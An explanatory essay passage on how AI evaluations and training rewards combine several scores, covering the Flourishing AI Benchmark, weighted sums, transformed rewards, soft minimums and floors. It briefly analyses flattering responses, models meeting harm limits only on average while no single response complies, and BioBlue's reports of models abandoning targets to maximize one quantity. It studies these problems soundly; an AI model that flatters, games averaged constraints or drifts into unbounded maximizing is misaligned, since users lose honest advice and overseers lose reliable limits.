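The Flourishing AI Benchmark, a test of AI systems, uses the same mean. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which is a project of Gloo, a technology company that works with faith communities. It has seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The first version tested 28 language models on 1,229 questions.

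Each dimension has three component scores. The first is the share of factual questions the model answers correctly. The second is the grade that other language models, acting as experts, give its written answers to questions about that dimension. The third is a grade for its answers to questions about other dimensions, where they are relevant to this one. The benchmark takes the geometric mean of the three components, and then the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores.

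With a geometric mean, higher scores in some dimensions can make up for a poor score in another, unless that score is zero. Hilliard and colleagues write that models can't compensate in this way, but their own results show that they can. OpenAI's o3, the best of the first 28 models, scored 43 for faith and between 66 and 88 in the other six dimensions. Its geometric mean was 72, slightly below its arithmetic mean of 73.4. If its faith score had fallen by ten more points, a rise of about 4.5 per cent in each of the other scores would have made up for the loss.

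The geometric mean changes what a developer should work on. Ten more points for faith would have raised o3's total by 2.2 points, and ten more for finances, its best dimension, by 1.1. Under the arithmetic mean, either gain would have added 1.4.

Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) gives June 2026 results for 36 models. The best, including GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT OSS 120B, scored 83 or 84, below the 90 points that the benchmark treats as strong alignment. Average scores ranged from 70 for character to 84 for finances and relationships. The average for faith was 80. The 2025 average of 35 isn't comparable, because the test had changed to a set of 807 questions by the time of Gloo's December report, *Flourishing AI Initiative* (2025). A model with the average score in each dimension would get 79.1 under the geometric mean and 79.3 under the arithmetic mean, so the choice of mean hardly matters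 when scores are this even.

A geometric mean is more vulnerable than an arithmetic mean to a badly measured dimension. The factual questions about character describe two situations, such as helping a friend escape from prison, and ask which of them involve clear wrongdoing. With four possible answers, guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. In 2025 GPT-4o mini was right 6 per cent of the time, although its written answers about character scored 85. A result so far below chance suggests a problem with the format of the questions or answers more than with the model's grasp of right and wrong. If the model had guessed, its overall score would have been about 57 instead of 53.

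The same questions probably caused much of a later decline in GPT-5.1's overall score, which fell from 83 to 79 between December 2025 and June 2026. Over the same period, its accuracy on these questions fell from 83 to 37 per cent. That accuracy is one of 21 equally weighted components, so its fall alone would lower the geometric mean by about 3.1 points, compared with 2.2 if the benchmark used arithmetic means throughout. Gloo also reports lower grades for written answers, and plans to improve the character questions.

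Hilliard and colleagues note that the researcher whose framework they adapted regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing rather than a component of it, and that financial stability isn't an end in itself either. If something is only a cause of well-being, other causes can replace it. But a geometric mean that includes faith still penalizes a model for poor answers about faith, even when the user is an atheist who flourishes without it.

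### Even scores and balanced lives

An even score shows that a model answers questions on seven topics about equally well, not that the people who use it live balanced lives. Someone might ask an evenly skilled model only about work, follow its excellent advice and see less of their friends. Another person might use a model that is very bad at questions about health and faith, and lose nothing because they have a good doctor and a good priest.

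The scores for answers to questions about other dimensions come closer to what matters. If someone asks how to invest their retirement savings and the model suggests talking it over with their family, the relationships judge grades that part of the answer. But the judge decides whether an answer is relevant by looking only at the answer, so a model that never mentions the family may get no grade for relationships. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that their questions don't involve extended conversations and that finding out whether the advice helps people flourish would require following people over time.

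Such a study would also have to combine the goods within each life before averaging across people. Suppose one user has ten units of friendship and no achievement, and another has ten of achievement and no friendship. Each life has a geometric mean of 0, but averaging across the two users first gives five of each good, which looks perfectly balanced and has a geometric mean of 5. National averages have the same limitation. Even UNDP's inequality-adjusted index doesn't show whether the people with the worst health also have the least schooling and income.

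### When a weighted sum of rewards misses the balanced option

Developers also combine scores when they train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs with high rewards. Developers may reward a language model separately for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and the simplest way to combine these rewards is a weighted sum.

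A weighted sum can make a balanced option unreachable. Suppose a model can respond to a bad poem in three ways:

| Response | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 10 | 0 |
| Flattering | 0 | 10 |
| Tactful | 4 | 4 |

If honesty has weight *w* and kindness has weight 1 − *w*, the blunt response scores 10*w*, the flattering one scores 10(1 − *w*) and the tactful one scores 4. Either the blunt or the flattering response always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights makes the tactful response best. On a graph, the tactful response lies inside the straight line between the other two, so the frontier bends inward. If the tactful response scored 6 on each quality, the frontier would bend outward and that response would be best under equal weights. Adding the square roots of the honesty and kindness scores makes the tactful response best even in the original example, with a total of 4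 compared with about 3.2 for each of the others.

This argument assumes that the quality of each response matters. If only the average over many responses matters, the weighted sum is adequate. A model that was blunt half the time and flattering half the time would average 5 for honesty and 5 for kindness, higher than a tactful response scores on either. But no user would receive a response that was both honest and kind, just as neither user in the earlier example had both friendship and achievement.

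In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also start from the failure of fixed weights when the frontier bends inward. Their method adjusts the weights during training, which can change the course and result of training. But in the example above, no weights would ever make the tactful response the best of the three.

Another recent proposal addresses a different problem with adding rewards. A common training method generates several responses to the same prompt, adds up the rewards for each, and rescales the totals by their average and spread. Suppose there are two responses, one of which meets neither of two goals. The method reinforces the other response equally whether it meets one goal or both, because totals of 0 and 1 rescale to the same values as totals of 0 and 2. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rescales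 each reward separately before adding them. This reinforces meeting both goals more strongly than meeting one, but it still adds the rewards, so it doesn't favour balance as such. Rescaling also magnifies small differences in any reward on which the responses are nearly equal, including differences that are only measurement error.

### Curves, soft minimums and floors

One remedy is to pass each reward through a curve with diminishing returns before adding. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) proposed a version for language models in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They subtract a reference level from each reward and then apply the function

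log(1 / (1 + e^(−z)))

where *z* is how far the reward is above the reference level. Raising *z* from −3 to 0 adds about 2.4, raising it from 0 to 3 adds about 0.6, and raising it from 3 to 6 adds less than 0.05.

Suppose one response is 6 above the reference level for helpfulness and 3 below it for harmlessness, while another is 1 above for both. The first has the higher total when the raw rewards are added, 3 to 2, but the second has the higher total when the transformed rewards are added, −0.6 to −3.1. Wang and colleagues interpret each transformed reward as the logarithm of the probability that the response is good in that respect. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total represents the probability that the response is good in every respect. In their experiments, models trained this way to be both helpful and harmless did substantially better than models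 trained on untransformed rewards.

The drawback is that training depends on where the reference level is. When a reward is well above that level, increasing it further adds little, so training does little to move the model from good to excellent. Well below the level, the curve is almost a straight line. If a response is 3 below the reference level in one respect and 6 below in another, the two rewards trade off at nearly one for one, and the method gives almost no priority to the worse of them. The method therefore prevents a very good score from outweighing a poor one, but does little to stop gains in one poor score from offsetting losses in another.

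A second remedy is to maximize the lowest reward. A strict minimum is awkward for training because improving any other score brings no reward. A soft minimum avoids this. For *n* scores, one version is

−(1/k) · log((e^(−k·x₁) + … + e^(−k·xₙ)) / n)

where *k* sets how close the result is to the strict minimum. For the scores 90, 90 and 20, it gives about 61 when *k* is 0.01 and 31 when *k* is 0.1. In the first case, the lowest score accounts for half the effect of a small improvement in all three. In the second, it accounts for more than 99 per cent, so the soft minimum is already nearly as one-sided as the strict one.

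Both versions need scores on a common scale, because they compare a score of 20 in one dimension with a score of 90 in another. They are also highly sensitive to measurement errors. Suppose a model is equally good in seven dimensions, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The lowest of the seven scores will on average be about 13.5 points below the true level. Training would then concentrate on whichever dimension had the largest downward error. If one dimension always scored too low because its questions were faulty, as may have happened with character in the Flourishing AI Benchmark, training would keep targeting a weakness that didn't exist.

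A third remedy is to set a floor for some rewards and maximize the others. If honesty and kindness must both be at least 3, only the tactful response qualifies. Somebody has to decide where to set the floors. Like minimum levels in a life, the floors also don't determine how to trade off rewards above them or what to do if no response meets them all.

Floors can fail in a less obvious way when they apply only to averages. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harmfulness of its responses below a limit. Their method increases the penalty for harm when the model exceeds the limit and reduces it otherwise. In the poem example, a model that was blunt 70 per cent of the time and flattering 30 per cent would average 7 for honesty and 3 for kindness. It would meet both floors on average, though none of its responses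 would meet both. To prevent this, both floors have to apply to every response, which is harder to enforce when the measurements are noisy.

### Keeping several needs in balance over a long run

A reward that favours balance doesn't guarantee that the trained system will keep things in balance. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas et al., 2025) tested whether language models keep several needs in balance over many decisions in simple text-based simulations. In some, a model had to keep quantities near a target, as an animal must eat neither too little nor too much. In others, it had to increase two quantities that each had diminishing returns, so it would score best by attending to both.

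The models often did well at first, and in some runs until the end. In others, they began to maximize a single quantity without limit, ignoring the targets or neglecting the other quantity, and they usually didn't recover. Pihlakas and colleagues don't think the models had simply become incoherent, because the failures followed the same pattern. The models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for later ones.

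The simulations with diminishing returns are closer to the question of balance than those with targets. Exceeding a target shows that a model has stopped following the instruction, but most theories of well-being set no target above which more friendship or knowledge is bad. With diminishing returns, more of either quantity always helps, and the mistake is to neglect one of them.

Short tests can miss this mistake. Suppose a system produces one unit per step for 100 steps, dividing its effort evenly between *x* and *y* for the first 20 and spending the rest on *x*. After 20 steps it has 10 units of each, so a test that stopped there would show no imbalance. After 100 steps it has 90 units of *x* and 10 of *y*, with a geometric mean of 30, compared with 50 for an even split throughout.
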